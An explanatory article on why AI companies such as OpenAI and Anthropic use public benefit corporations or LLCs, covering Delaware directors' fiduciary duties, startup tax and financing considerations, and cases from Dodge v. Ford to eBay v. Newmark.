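# Why AI companies choose public benefit corporations and LLCs over ordinary Delaware corporations

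## Corporations, LLCs and the duties of the people who run them

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, the technology behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Most American technology startups are ordinary corporations, meaning Delaware stock corporations without public benefit status, but these two companies took other legal forms. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. It later ran its business through a limited partnership (a firm that one partner manages and the others mainly fund) and then through a limited liability company (LLC), before turning that business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. Anthropic has been a PBC since its founding in 2021 and remained one when it listed its shares in November 2026, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump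 in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The two best-known AI startups avoided the legal form that almost every other startup takes. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss traces this choice to a worry that directors' duty to increase the value of the enterprise would rule out a strong commitment to the public interest. Weiss thinks the worry is largely overstated. Judging it requires knowing what a corporation is, what its directors owe and to whom, and how closely a court will examine their conduct when someone challenges it.

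### Charter, board and stock

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, with its own property, contracts and debts. Founders create one in Delaware by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the Department of State. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires the charter to give the company's name, address, purpose and stock, and the purpose can be as broad as any lawful activity. Founders may add other provisions, such as special voting rights for one class of stock. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the corporation continues indefinitely and its stockholders are not personally liable for its debts.

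Section 141 of the Delaware Code puts a corporation's board of directors, not its stockholders, in charge of running the company. The board hires the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. Stockholders elect the directors, and a majority of the voting shares can normally remove them, with or without cause. The charter can change these rules, for example by letting the holders of one class of stock elect some of the directors, an arrangement central to Anthropic's structure.

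Common stock is the default kind. Its holders, called residual claimants, get whatever remains after the company has met everyone else's contractual claims. Preferred stock carries extra rights under the charter, typically the right to get money back before common stockholders do if someone buys the company. Founders and employees of startups usually hold common stock. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in startups with money from pension funds, endowments and other investors, usually take preferred. The difference affects what directors owe stockholders. In *Trados*, a 2013 decision reprinted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that preferred stockholders must look to their contract for their special rights and can rely on the directors' general duties only for the rights they share with common stockholders.

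An LLC also shields its owners from the debts of the business, but it needs no board. Its owners, called members, govern it by a contract called the operating agreement. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, this contract may be written, oral or implied. By default the members manage the company, with votes in proportion to their shares of the profits. They may instead appoint a manager, and the agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate that manager's fiduciary duties. If the agreement doesn't change those duties, Delaware courts hold the manager to the duties of a corporate director, according to *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in an LLC Operating Agreement*, a note by the law firm Weil.

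A PBC is a corporation with a charter, a board and stockholders, and it exists to make a profit. Delaware's corporation law applies to it in full, except where a short subchapter adds to the rules or changes them. The main change is that the charter names a public benefit, which directors must balance against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. A PBC differs from a nonprofit, which has no stockholders and generally pays no federal income tax. PBCs get no special tax exemption, as an explainer in the Cyprus Mail pointed out in January 2025. They also don't need a special kind of share. In the notice that closed its offering, Anthropic (2026) described the shares it had sold as Class A common stock, at $83 each.

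### Care and loyalty

Stockholders provide a corporation's money, and directors decide how to use it. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, presents fiduciary duties as the law's response to that arrangement. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act carefully and loyally for someone else's benefit. Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

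The duty of care concerns how directors make decisions. They must take the care that a reasonably prudent person in their position would think appropriate, which mostly means informing themselves before they act. According to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*, judges look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it, and whether they took expert advice. A board that approved the release of a powerful model after a ten-minute call, without asking for the test results, would risk a claim that it had breached this duty.

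The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for themselves. For example, a director may not push through an unfair contract with a firm the director owns, or profit from the company's secrets. Directors also may not have the company break the law, even when doing so would be profitable.

A harder case is a director who takes nothing personally but spends the company's money to protect strangers. That director has also put somebody ahead of the stockholders, but may have studied the decision carefully for months, so the duty of care doesn't settle the question. Whether the director has been disloyal depends on what counts as the company's best interest. That can differ between an ordinary corporation and a PBC, and the members of an LLC can define it themselves.

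### Who can sue

As long as a corporation is solvent, only the corporation and its stockholders can enforce these duties. Customers, employees and the public may have claims under other laws, for instance if a product injures them, but they cannot sue directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Even in a PBC, whose directors must weigh the interests of outsiders, the Delaware Code does not let those outsiders enforce that duty.

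The board decides whether the corporation sues anyone, and a board will rarely choose to sue itself. A derivative suit addresses this problem by letting a stockholder assert a claim on the corporation's behalf, as *The Basics of Directors' Duties in Delaware* (Palm and Kearney, 1997) explains. The company collects any damages. A stockholder with a separate injury, such as the loss of a right to vote, can sue directly.

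*Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 Delaware Supreme Court decision that Open Casebook also reprints, is an example of a derivative suit. Meyers Parking System gave an employment contract to Leo Fink, a 75-year-old director who owned 47% of its stock. The contract paid him $150,000 a year plus a share of profits, then made him a consultant for life, and payment was guaranteed even if he could not do the work. Harry Lewis, a stockholder, sued on the company's behalf, alleging that the directors had approved the contract only because Fink had picked all of them. The court told Lewis to rewrite his complaint because a stockholder must first ask the board to pursue the claim or plead specific facts showing that asking would be futile, and he had done neither.

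Even a stockholder who wins a lawsuit may collect nothing from the directors. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. The waiver covers only damages, so a court could still order a board to halt a careless transaction.

### How closely courts check

Delaware law distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what the duties of care and loyalty require of directors, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies to decide whether directors complied. Vice Chancellor Cook restated this distinction in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* According to *Trados*, the standard of review is always more forgiving than the standard of conduct, so a director can fall short of these duties without a court finding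 a breach.

Courts review most decisions by directors under the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith. Unless a stockholder who sues can rebut that presumption, the court will not second-guess the decision unless it was irrational. Almost any decision with a logical connection to the company's objectives passes that test, even if it turned out badly. *Directors' and Officers' Duties of Care and Loyalty* quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's statement that judges do not "measure, weigh, or quantify directors' judgments"; they check the process instead. Directors lose the rule's protection for carelessness only if they were grossly negligent, which in corporate law means something close to reckless.

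Defenders of this leniency usually argue that stockholders want it. Good business decisions often carry unavoidable risk, and directors who expected a lawsuit after every failure would take fewer risks, including some that stockholders would have wanted them to take. The State of Delaware gives much the same reason for the gross negligence test.

Judges review a board's decision more closely when they have reason to doubt the directors' motives. If a board fights off a hostile takeover or sells control of the company, courts normally apply enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors acted reasonably. If most of the directors have a real conflict of interest, the test is entire fairness, and the directors must prove that both the process and the price were fair. Since it was amended in 2025, section 144 of the Delaware Code has protected many conflicted deals from challenge when properly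 informed, disinterested directors or stockholders approve them.

The facts of *Drakes Landing* illustrate how much discretion directors have. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. Two existing lenders offered money on terms that let them convert their loans into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three directors hired independent advisers, had them look for other offers, and approved the deal without holding the vote.

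The stockholders sued, but conceded that the three directors were disinterested and that they had no facts to show gross negligence. Cook dismissed the case before trial under a provision specific to PBCs. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) nevertheless describes that provision as a business judgment rule in statutory form.

### The delayed model

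A hypothetical example shows when these duties start to constrain an AI company. A lab has finished a new model and could release it tomorrow, but its safety team wants several more months of testing. No law requires the tests, no director has a conflict of interest, and the board has informed itself thoroughly. The board expects a delay to have the following effects.

| Effect of delaying | Who gains or loses | Expected amount |
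|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | Stockholders | −$400 million |
| Liability and lost custom avoided | Stockholders | +$100 million |
| Harm avoided that the company would never pay for | Outsiders | +$1 billion |
| **Net effect on stockholders** | | **−$300 million** |
| **Net effect on society, stockholders included** | | **+$700 million** |

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing $100 billion of damage counts as $1 billion. A company might never pay for such harm, because victims may be unable to trace it to the model or may have no legal claim. The damage may also exceed everything the company owns, and stockholders do not have to make up the difference.

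A real board would have only rough guesses at these figures. The example fixes them so that readers can't assume the conflict away by predicting that safety will pay for itself, as it sometimes does. If the testing saved the company $500 million instead of $100 million, delay would be good business and stockholders would have no reason to complain. Here the savings are too small to cover the cost of delay, and most of the benefit goes to people who own no stock.

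Whether the directors may delay the release, knowing that it will leave their stockholders $300 million worse off, is a separate question from whether they must delay it because outsiders stand to gain more than three times what stockholders lose. A legal form could allow the delay without requiring it, since a rule that protects directors who choose to wait puts no pressure on directors who would rather go ahead.

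## How the Delaware corporation became the default for startups

Lawyers across the United States usually tell founders of new businesses to form an LLC, according to *Explaining Choice-of-Entity Decisions by Silicon Valley Start-Ups* (Polsky, 2019). Lawyers who advise technology startups recommend a corporation instead, and venture capital funds typically make LLCs convert to corporations before they will invest. *Conflicting Fiduciary Duties and Fire Sales of VC-backed Start-ups* (Bian, Li and Nigro, 2022) estimated that about 5.8% of US startups were LLCs between late 2013 and 2020, before most of today's AI startups existed.

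Startups by default form a corporation instead of an LLC, and incorporate in Delaware instead of the founders' home state. Weiss attributes this default to tax, investors' expectations and transaction costs. Because these reasons are unrelated to how a company treats the public, founders who give up the ordinary corporation to protect a mission may face costs unrelated to that mission. Those costs are much higher for an LLC than for a PBC.

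### Two ways to tax a business

Unless it chooses otherwise, an LLC with several members has pass-through taxation, which means the company itself pays no federal income tax. Each year it divides its profit or loss among the members and sends each of them a Schedule K-1 showing their share. The members report their shares on their own tax returns and owe tax on any profit, even if the company has kept all the cash. If it pays them the cash later, they generally owe nothing more.

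A corporation pays tax on its own profit. If it pays out the rest as a dividend, the stockholders pay tax on that too. Tax lawyers call a company taxed this way a C corporation, whether it is an ordinary corporation or a PBC.

This double taxation used to be a strong argument for the LLC. Polsky gives the example of a business earning $100. When the corporate tax rate was 35%, a corporation would have had $65 left to distribute, and a stockholder paying 20% on the dividend would have kept $52. The owner of a pass-through business, paying 40%, would have kept $60. Congress cut the corporate rate to 21% starting in 2018. With a top personal rate of 37%, the stockholder now keeps about $63.20 and the pass-through owner $63, before state taxes and federal adjustments.

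Startups typically lose money for years, so they seldom have profits to tax twice. Those that become profitable have often gone public or been bought by a public company by then. Public companies generally pay corporate tax whatever their legal form, so starting as an LLC would have saved little tax on those later profits.

### Why funds avoid pass-through income

A venture capital fund is usually a partnership, so income from a pass-through company flows through the fund to its investors, including pension funds, university endowments, charitable foundations and foreign investors. According to Polsky, most of the money in venture capital comes from investors that owe no US income tax.

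An endowment normally pays no tax on dividends or on gains from selling stock, but it owes tax on income from a business unrelated to its charitable purpose. Suppose an LLC earns $10 million from such a business, a fund owns 20% of the LLC, and an endowment has supplied 10% of the fund's money. The endowment must report and pay tax on its $200,000 share of the income. If a corporation earned the same $10 million, the corporation would pay the tax and the endowment would have nothing to report.

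Foreign investors face a similar problem, because a share in an American pass-through business makes them US taxpayers. Polsky writes that both groups hate filing US returns and typically refuse to join funds that might require it. The problem arises when the business makes a profit or the fund sells its stake at a gain, but not in years when the business loses money. Some state and local pension funds consider themselves immune from the tax on business income and worry less about it.

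A fund can get around the difficulty by placing a corporation, known as a blocker, between its investors and the LLC. The blocker receives the K-1, files the return and pays the tax. The investors own only the blocker's stock, so they still bear the cost of the tax but no longer have to report it. The fund usually needs a separate blocker for each LLC it invests in. It doesn't need one if the founders make the startup a corporation.

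Polsky argues that earlier scholars underestimated the paperwork. By the time of a successful sale or listing, a startup may have a hundred or more direct owners, and as an LLC it would have to send each of them a K-1 tax form every year. A venture capital fund could not finish its own tax return until every LLC in its portfolio had sent its K-1. Some investors hold their stakes through a fund of funds, which may invest in more than ten venture capital funds and would have to wait for all of them. One late or corrected form could delay the tax returns of everyone further up the chain.

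Startups are also unusually likely never to send the form. Polsky notes that the failure rate of startups in early-stage funds can approach or exceed 90%, even in funds that do well overall. When a startup runs out of money, its employees leave and nobody has much reason to stay and prepare tax forms. The owners then can't file accurate returns or claim their share of the losses. An ordinary small business with five local owners and a building to sell is far less likely to have this problem.

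### Employee equity

Startups often can't match large technology companies' salaries, so they offer employees a share of any future gains. Corporations usually do this with stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a price fixed when they receive the options. Employees know what options are, and many of their friends have them.

LLCs can grant options on their membership units, but tax specialists dislike these because the law on how to tax them is unclear. LLCs more commonly grant profits interests, which entitle the holder to a share of future growth in the company's value. A profits interest can pay out much like an option, sometimes with a lower tax bill. But for tax purposes, its holder becomes a partner, gets a K-1, and no longer counts as an employee. An engineer whose employer used to withhold tax from each paycheck must now estimate the tax and pay the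 government directly.

According to Polsky, employees value stock options more than profits interests that are worth the same. A company using profits interests may therefore have to offer more equity or cash to hire the same person. That matters to an AI company trying to hire researchers away from much richer firms.

### The exclusion for small business stock

Section 1202 of the federal tax code exempts some or all of an individual's gain from selling qualified small business stock from federal income tax. People who invest through a venture capital fund can benefit too. The stock must be in a C corporation, so a stake in an LLC with pass-through taxation doesn't qualify. Congress made the exclusion more generous in July 2025. Foley & Lardner's *One Big Beautiful Bill Updates to Qualified Small Business Stock Rules* describes the changes as the first substantive amendments in over a decade.

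San José State University's *§1202 Partial exclusion for gain from certain small business stock* sets out the new text. For stock acquired after July 4, 2025, the main terms are:

- **Holding period.** The seller can exclude 50% of the gain after three years, 75% after four and 100% after five. Stock acquired earlier generally qualifies only after more than five years.
- **Limit on the gain.** For each company, the exclusion applies to at most $15 million of a person's gain over time or, if greater, ten times the tax cost of the stock sold that year. The dollar limit was previously $10 million.
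- **Size of the company.** The company's gross assets must not have exceeded $75 million before it issued the stock or immediately afterward. The previous limit was $50 million.
- **How the seller got the stock.** The seller must generally have acquired it from the company, in return for money, property or work.
- **Type of business.** The company must use at least 80% of its assets in an active business. Law, health care, consulting, finance and hotels are among the fields that don't qualify.

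The $15 million and $75 million figures rise with inflation in tax years after 2026.

If a founder pays $10,000 for stock when forming a corporation in January 2026 and sells it for $20.01 million in 2031, more than five years later, the gain is $20 million. The $15 million limit applies because it is larger than ten times the founder's cost, which is $100,000.

| | With the exclusion | Without it |
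|---|---|---|
| Gain | $20 million | $20 million |
| Amount excluded | $15 million | $0 |
| Taxable gain | $5 million | $20 million |
| **Federal capital gains tax at 20%** | **$1 million** | **$4 million** |

The exclusion saves the founder $3 million, ignoring inflation adjustments, state taxes and other, smaller federal taxes. If the founder had sold after three years, it would have covered half of the first $15 million, or $7.5 million.

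A founder who started with an LLC could convert it into a corporation later, but the holding period for the Section 1202 exclusion would begin only at the conversion. Waiting could also make the company ineligible. Section 1202 generally measures a corporation's assets by its cash and the tax cost of its other property, so software developed in-house may add little to the total even if it is very valuable. Property that owners contribute to a new corporation, however, counts at its market value. If an LLC's technology was already worth $200 million when it converted, the new corporation would exceed the asset limit from the start.

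A well-funded AI company also outgrows the exclusion quickly. Any stock it issues after its gross assets pass $75 million is ineligible, but founders, early employees and early investors can still use the exclusion for stock they received before then.

Section 1202 has made the corporation more attractive to these people, but it doesn't explain how the corporation became the default. When Congress created the exclusion in 1993, it covered only half of the gain and the rest was taxed at 28%, according to FBT Gibbons' *Determining Section 1202 Exclusion Percentage When Selling QSBS*. Few businesses would have become corporations for that, and Congress didn't raise the share to 75% until 2009 and 100% until 2010, long after startups had settled on the corporation. The latest change may draw in a few more companies. Bloomberg Law's *Expanded Tax Break in GOP Law Has Startups Talking Restructuring*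 reported in January 2026 that entrepreneurs were considering new structures to take advantage of it.

### The losses startups give up

The corporation has a tax disadvantage that puzzled scholars for decades. If a startup is an LLC and loses $10 million in a year, a profitable company that owns 30% of it can deduct $3 million from its own income and save $630,000 in tax at the current corporate rate. If the startup is a corporation, the investor can't deduct any of the loss. The startup can use the loss to reduce tax on later profits, but most startups fail before they have any.

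The tax scholar Joseph Bankman drew attention to this in *The Structure of Silicon Valley Start-Ups* (1994). He argued that profitable corporations should be the ideal investors in startups because they could use the losses at once. Yet they provided very little of the money. One possible explanation was a "gambler's mentality", in which founders and investors expected to win and didn't want to plan for losses. Bankman did not think this was the main cause, and he found no single explanation.

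Fleischer (2003), in *The Rational Exuberance of Structuring Venture Capital Startups*, returned to the question after the dot-com crash, when investors had good reason to think about losses. New commitments to venture capital funds had fallen by 62% in 2001, but startups were still forming corporations, so optimism alone was a poor explanation. Fleischer argued that the choice was rational, at least for the people making it. Many investors could not fully use the losses, and the fund managers who structured the deals did not share in them. The managers did share in the gains, which were taxed more favorably if the startup had been a corporation from the outset. Corporations were also simpler to run and sell.

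If fund managers ignore losses because their investors bear them, the corporation may suit the managers better than it suits the investors.

Polsky's figures suggest that individual investors, at least, give up less by investing in corporations instead of LLCs than it appears. Tax law generally prevents people from deducting losses from a business they don't help run until they have income from similar investments or sell their stake. Polsky imagines someone who puts $1 million into each of five startups. One sells for $10 million in the sixth year, and the other four become worthless in the seventh. With LLCs, the investor can deduct all $5 million of losses in the sixth year and keeps $9 million after tax. With corporations, the investor keeps $8.2 million that year but has $4 million of capital losses to use the next year, which could save up to $800,000 at a 20% tax rate. If the investor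 has other gains to offset, the LLC's main advantage is that the tax savings come a year earlier.

An LLC offers a potentially larger benefit when somebody buys the business. The buyer can treat the deal as a purchase of assets and deduct much of the price from its taxable income over the following years. In theory, this makes the business worth roughly 20% more to the buyer. A corporation usually can't offer this without triggering two layers of tax that cost more than the 20% premium. In Polsky's example of a $1 billion startup, owners who don't need blockers hold 40%, so their share of the premium would be $80 million.

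Polsky doubts that buyers actually pay sellers extra for future tax deductions. Startups hope to list their shares or sell to a public company, and the conventional view is that such deductions do little to raise a public company's share price. A public buyer would then have little reason to pay more for them. The argument depends heavily on that view, which Polsky calls perplexing. If it is wrong, or if more investors could use early losses, startups are giving up a good deal of money. Across venture-backed companies, the forgone tax savings may be worth nearly 5% of the equity invested, well above the direct cost of running LLCs. Habit probably explains some of the preference for corporations, because a founder who chooses another form has to explain it to every investor, employee and lawyer involved.

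### Stock that investors know how to own

Venture capital funds generally have to wind up after about ten years, so they want to sell each investment well before then. A stock market listing is one of the best outcomes. Public investors are thought to prefer corporations, and an LLC usually has to convert to one before listing.

This alone is a weak reason to start as a corporation. Bankman estimated in 1994 that converting would cost at most $200,000, and Polsky considers even $500,000 small compared with the possible tax benefits of an LLC. A PBC doesn't have to convert. Weiss cites Lemonade, an insurance technology startup that went public as a PBC.

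Preferred stock probably matters more to investors, because it protects them in a familiar way. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for preferred stock that it can convert into 20% of a startup's common stock. If someone buys the startup for $30 million, the fund takes its $10 million back first, instead of the $6 million that a 20% share would bring. If the startup sells for $500 million, the fund converts and receives $100 million. Weiss describes this arrangement as a prominent market standard.

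An operating agreement could give LLC members the same rights, but its drafters would have to write them into the contract, and the fund's lawyers would have to check that they worked as intended. With a corporation, both sides start with stock, a board and rules they already understand.

### A common language for investors

*The Hidden Legal Constraints to Startup and VC Growth*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that most venture-backed startups incorporate in Delaware for its corporate law, which lawyers widely regard as flexible. Delaware also has the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide corporate disputes without a jury. Their many published decisions help lawyers predict how a new dispute will turn out. Tax does little to explain the choice, since a corporation pays the same federal income tax wherever it incorporates.

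Scholars have long disagreed about why Delaware attracts companies. Some think its law makes companies more valuable, while others think it favors the insiders who choose where to incorporate, at the expense of everyone else.

Broughman, Fried and Ibrahim (2014), in *Delaware Law as Lingua Franca*, tested another explanation. Suppose a startup in Ohio wants money from a fund in California. The founders' lawyers know Ohio law and the fund's lawyers know California law, but both know Delaware law. Choosing Delaware saves either side from learning unfamiliar rules, even if Ohio's are just as good.

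*Delaware Law as Lingua Franca* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) summarizes a study of where 1,850 venture-backed startups incorporated. Familiarity with a state's corporate law appeared to matter more than the law's flexibility or the quality of the state's courts, both of which earlier research had linked to the choice. Startups nearly always choose either their home state or Delaware. About two-thirds begin in Delaware, and only around one in thirty picks a third state. More would presumably do so if founders were comparing all fifty states on their merits.

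The companies in the study chose where to incorporate, so it can't rule out every other difference between those that chose Delaware and those that chose their home state. It also doesn't show that the quality of Delaware's law is irrelevant. Good law and good courts may have given Delaware its lead, and familiarity may now help it keep that lead, which would make it hard for another state to catch up even with equally good law.

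Some companies have recently chosen Nevada or Texas instead of Delaware. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for example, started as a Nevada benefit corporation. But Delaware was still the default in early 2025. Walker (2025), in *Delaware Still Gets 90 Percent of C-Corp Startup Incorporations*, reported that about nine in ten startup corporations using Carta, a service that tracks who owns a company's shares, were in Delaware, a proportion that had barely changed in five years. These figures cover only Carta's customers and predate any shift later in 2025 or in 2026.

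### Standard documents

Familiarity also reduces legal costs. In 2003 the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade group, drafted a model term sheet and five related financing agreements. The Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett later studied almost 5,000 charters that startups filed for their Series A round, usually the first large investment by venture capital funds. Fewer than 3% followed the association's model in 2004, but 85% did in 2022, according to The Deal.

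The model charter sets out terms such as who gets paid first in a sale, how preferred stock converts and which decisions investors can veto. Lawyers on both sides know the standard wording, so they can concentrate on the price and the few clauses they need to change for a particular deal. This saves legal work in each round of investment, and the savings grow as more companies use the forms, because more lawyers learn them.

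The association wrote its charter for corporations, and Weiss says an LLC would have to adapt it significantly. A PBC can use it almost unchanged, and Herzog's *Choosing Between a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation and a Traditional C-Corporation Structure* (2025) advises AI founders that most model forms need only minor changes to reflect PBC status. The law firm adds that convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into stock, work the same way in PBCs and traditional corporations.

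### What the other forms can fix

An LLC can avoid many of the tax problems by electing to be taxed as a corporation. It then pays tax on its own profits and stops issuing K-1s, so endowments and foreign investors no longer need a blocker. Its membership interests should also count as stock for section 1202. But the owners give up the single layer of tax and the right to deduct the company's early losses.

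Electing to be taxed as a corporation changes only an LLC's tax treatment. Investors' lawyers must still read a long operating agreement that differs from the forms they know, employees receive units instead of shares, and the company will probably have to convert before it goes public. Without pass-through taxation, the LLC's main remaining advantage for founders is freedom of contract, including the freedom to rewrite or remove its managers' fiduciary duties. Few startups want that freedom enough to accept the extra legal work.

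Founders who choose a PBC keep nearly all the practical advantages of an ordinary Delaware corporation. A PBC receives the same federal and state tax treatment, so it needs no tax election. It can issue preferred stock and stock options, and its stock can qualify under section 1202 on the same terms. However, some investors may need an explanation of the directors' different duties, and venture capital funds have invested in PBCs far less often than in ordinary corporations.

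| | Ordinary corporation | PBC | LLC with pass-through taxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays tax on profits** | The company, then stockholders on any dividends | Same as an ordinary corporation | The members |
| **Who can use early losses** | The company, if it later makes a profit | Same as an ordinary corporation | The members, within limits |
| **Tax-exempt and foreign investors** | Can hold stock without a blocker | Same as an ordinary corporation | Usually need a blocker |
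| **Section 1202 exclusion** | Available if the company and seller qualify | Same as an ordinary corporation | Unavailable |
| **Usual employee equity** | Stock options | Stock options | Profits interests |
| **Model investment documents** | Ready to use | Need minor changes | Need significant changes |
| **Stock market listing** | Can list directly | Can list directly | Usually converts first |

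## What Delaware courts require directors to do for stockholders

Directors of an ordinary corporation must try to increase its value for its stockholders. They may help employees, customers or the public, but only as a means to that end. Lawyers call this view shareholder primacy. Delaware courts enforce it unevenly. They almost never overturn an everyday business decision, they examine a sale of the company for cash much more closely, and they don't let directors openly run the company for someone other than its stockholders.

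As a result, a board that delays an AI model for more testing might be within its rights or in breach of its duty, depending on why it waited and whether it was selling the company at the time.

### Henry Ford's dividend

The most famous case on shareholder primacy comes from Michigan. In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of about $112 million. It had paid large special dividends for several years, but Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the stock, decided to stop them, build an enormous new plant, and cut the price of the company's car from $440 to $360. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% of Ford and had started a rival car company, sued for a dividend.

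Ford could have made the obvious business defense that a bigger plant and cheaper cars would bring in more customers and more profit later. Instead, he said that the company had made too much money and that he wanted to spread the benefits to workers and car buyers.

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford to pay a special dividend of about $19.3 million. It reasoned that a business corporation exists mainly to make money for its stockholders, and that directors may choose how to pursue that goal but may not replace it with another. The court still let Ford build its planned plant, because the judges did not consider themselves business experts and Ford's plans had worked well in the past.

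Delaware courts don't have to follow a Michigan decision, and courts rarely order a company to pay dividends. But Delaware judges have since made much the same distinction between a questionable business plan, which they leave alone, and a decision to stop working for the stockholders.

### Everyday decisions

Delaware directors can pay higher wages than they need to, give money to charity or run safety tests that no law requires, because spending that lowers this year's profit may raise the company's value later. Travis Laster (2013), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* that directors must aim to maximize a corporation's value over the long term, since it normally has no end date and its stockholders can't demand their money back.

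Directors also decide how long to wait for the benefits. They don't have to follow the wishes of stockholders, even a majority, if they believe in good faith that another course will serve stockholders better.

An AI company can easily find business reasons to be careful. Weiss lists bad publicity, lawsuits, tougher regulation, and the loss of customers, investors and talented staff. A startup may have more to fear from these than a large technology company, which has the money to survive a scandal.

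In the example of the delayed model, the board expects testing to save the company $100 million, which is less than the $400 million in profit it would lose by delaying. But that estimate depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Suppose a serious accident would cost the company $8 billion and the tests would prevent it. If the chance of an accident is 1.25%, testing saves an expected $100 million. If the chance is 6%, testing saves an expected $480 million, which is more than the lost profit.

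Directors who honestly believe the 6% figure meet their duty by waiting, but those who believe the 1.25% figure fail in it if they wait to protect strangers. A court would struggle to tell which figure a board believed, and under the business judgment rule it would normally ask only whether the delay had some rational business purpose.

### A sale for cash

Directors cannot justify a decision by its long-term benefit to stockholders when a buyer is about to buy out all the stockholders for cash, because they will no longer own any of the company. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), which arose from a takeover battle over a cosmetics company.

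Laster (2024) recounted the takeover battle for Revlon in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a later case about Meta. A company called Pantry Pride offered $47.50 a share for Revlon. Revlon's board thought the offer was too low and resisted it, partly by exchanging notes, a form of debt, for 10 million of Revlon's shares. Pantry Pride raised its offer to $53 and then to $56.25, and announced that it would top any rival bid. The board instead approved a sale to the private equity firm Forstmann Little at $57.25. The agreement gave Forstmann a claim on some of Revlon's most valuable assets and other protections that effectively ended the auction. In return, Forstmann promised to support the value of the notes, which had fallen in price.

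Forstmann had made the highest offer so far, but the board had shut out further bids partly to help the noteholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was disloyal to the stockholders. If Revlon had stayed independent, treating its lenders well might have helped it borrow more cheaply, which would have benefited stockholders. Once the board decided on a cash sale, that benefit would go to the buyer.

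*Revlon in Review* (Terrell, 2024) describes the resulting duty as seeking the highest price when a company is for sale or its break-up has become inevitable. Directors don't have to achieve a theoretical maximum. The law firm Faegre Drinker says in its guide (2022, updated June 2026) that they must take reasonable steps to get the best price available.

The duty doesn't force a board to put the company up for sale. In 2011 the Court of Chancery allowed the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, to keep blocking a takeover because they believed the company was worth more on its own. Directors also have more freedom in a merger paid for in shares if no single stockholder will control the combined company. The stockholders then keep an investment whose long-term value the directors can consider.

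Suppose the AI lab's board decides to sell the company for cash before the lab finishes testing the model. One buyer offers $10 billion and promises to complete the tests. Another offers $10.3 billion and plans to release the model the next day. If both buyers are equally able to pay, the directors can't take the lower offer to protect the public. They also can't justify it by arguing that careful testing will protect the company's reputation, because the present stockholders will no longer own the company. They could choose the lower offer for a reason that helps those stockholders, such as a serious risk that the higher bidder's financing will fail.

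The $300 million difference between the offers equals the stockholders' net loss from the delay in the original example. The directors of an independent company could probably impose that loss without a court intervening, but in a cash sale the loss is visible in the price, and the court examines their reasons more closely.

### An open refusal to seek profit

Craigslist, the classified advertising website, gave the Court of Chancery an unusually clear example of directors who did not want to maximize profit. It ran almost all advertisements for free, charging only for job listings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. It had about 34 employees and did no marketing. Its founder, Craig Newmark, owned 42.6% of the stock, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned 29%. The online marketplace eBay had bought the other 28.4% in 2004 for $32 million.

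In 2007 eBay launched a competing classifieds site. Newmark and Buckmaster asked it to sell its craigslist shares, and it refused. They then used their power as directors to take three steps against eBay:

- They adopted a rights plan, also called a poison pill, which stopped eBay from buying more shares and made it hard to sell its whole stake to one buyer.
- They staggered the elections to the board, so that eBay no longer had enough votes to choose a director by itself.
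- They offered new shares to stockholders who gave craigslist the first chance to buy their stock. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted and eBay declined, which reduced its stake to 24.9%.

Craigslist's directors, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, defended the rights plan as a way to protect the company's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs and start charging users for more services. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), Chandler, then the head of the Court of Chancery, rejected this defense. He found that they had adopted the plan to punish eBay for competing. Even if they had meant to protect the culture, they had not shown that the culture increased the value of the stock. Chandler wrote that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least" that directors of a for-profit corporation promote its value for the stockholders.

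The defendants could have made a better business case. Buckmaster testified that craigslist owed its success to its community mission. Chandler accepted that free listings might attract the crowds that employers and brokers paid to reach, but he called that a sales tactic, not a culture. The directors made no serious attempt to prove that refusing to charge for more services led to higher profits.

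Chandler canceled the rights plan and the share offer but upheld the staggered board. The directors had a business reason to stagger the board, because doing so kept a competitor out of confidential board meetings. He also reviewed the staggered board under the more lenient business judgment rule, because the two men would have controlled the board with or without it. The rights plan had to pass the stricter test for takeover defenses.

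Chandler did not require craigslist to charge for any more listings, though some accounts treat the decision as an order to maximize profit. eBay had challenged the steps Newmark and Buckmaster took against it as a stockholder, not the free website. Chandler also observed that nobody could have objected if the two men had been the only stockholders affected. The conflict arose because eBay wanted a return on its stake, and Newmark and Buckmaster had each accepted $8 million in the deal that made it a stockholder.

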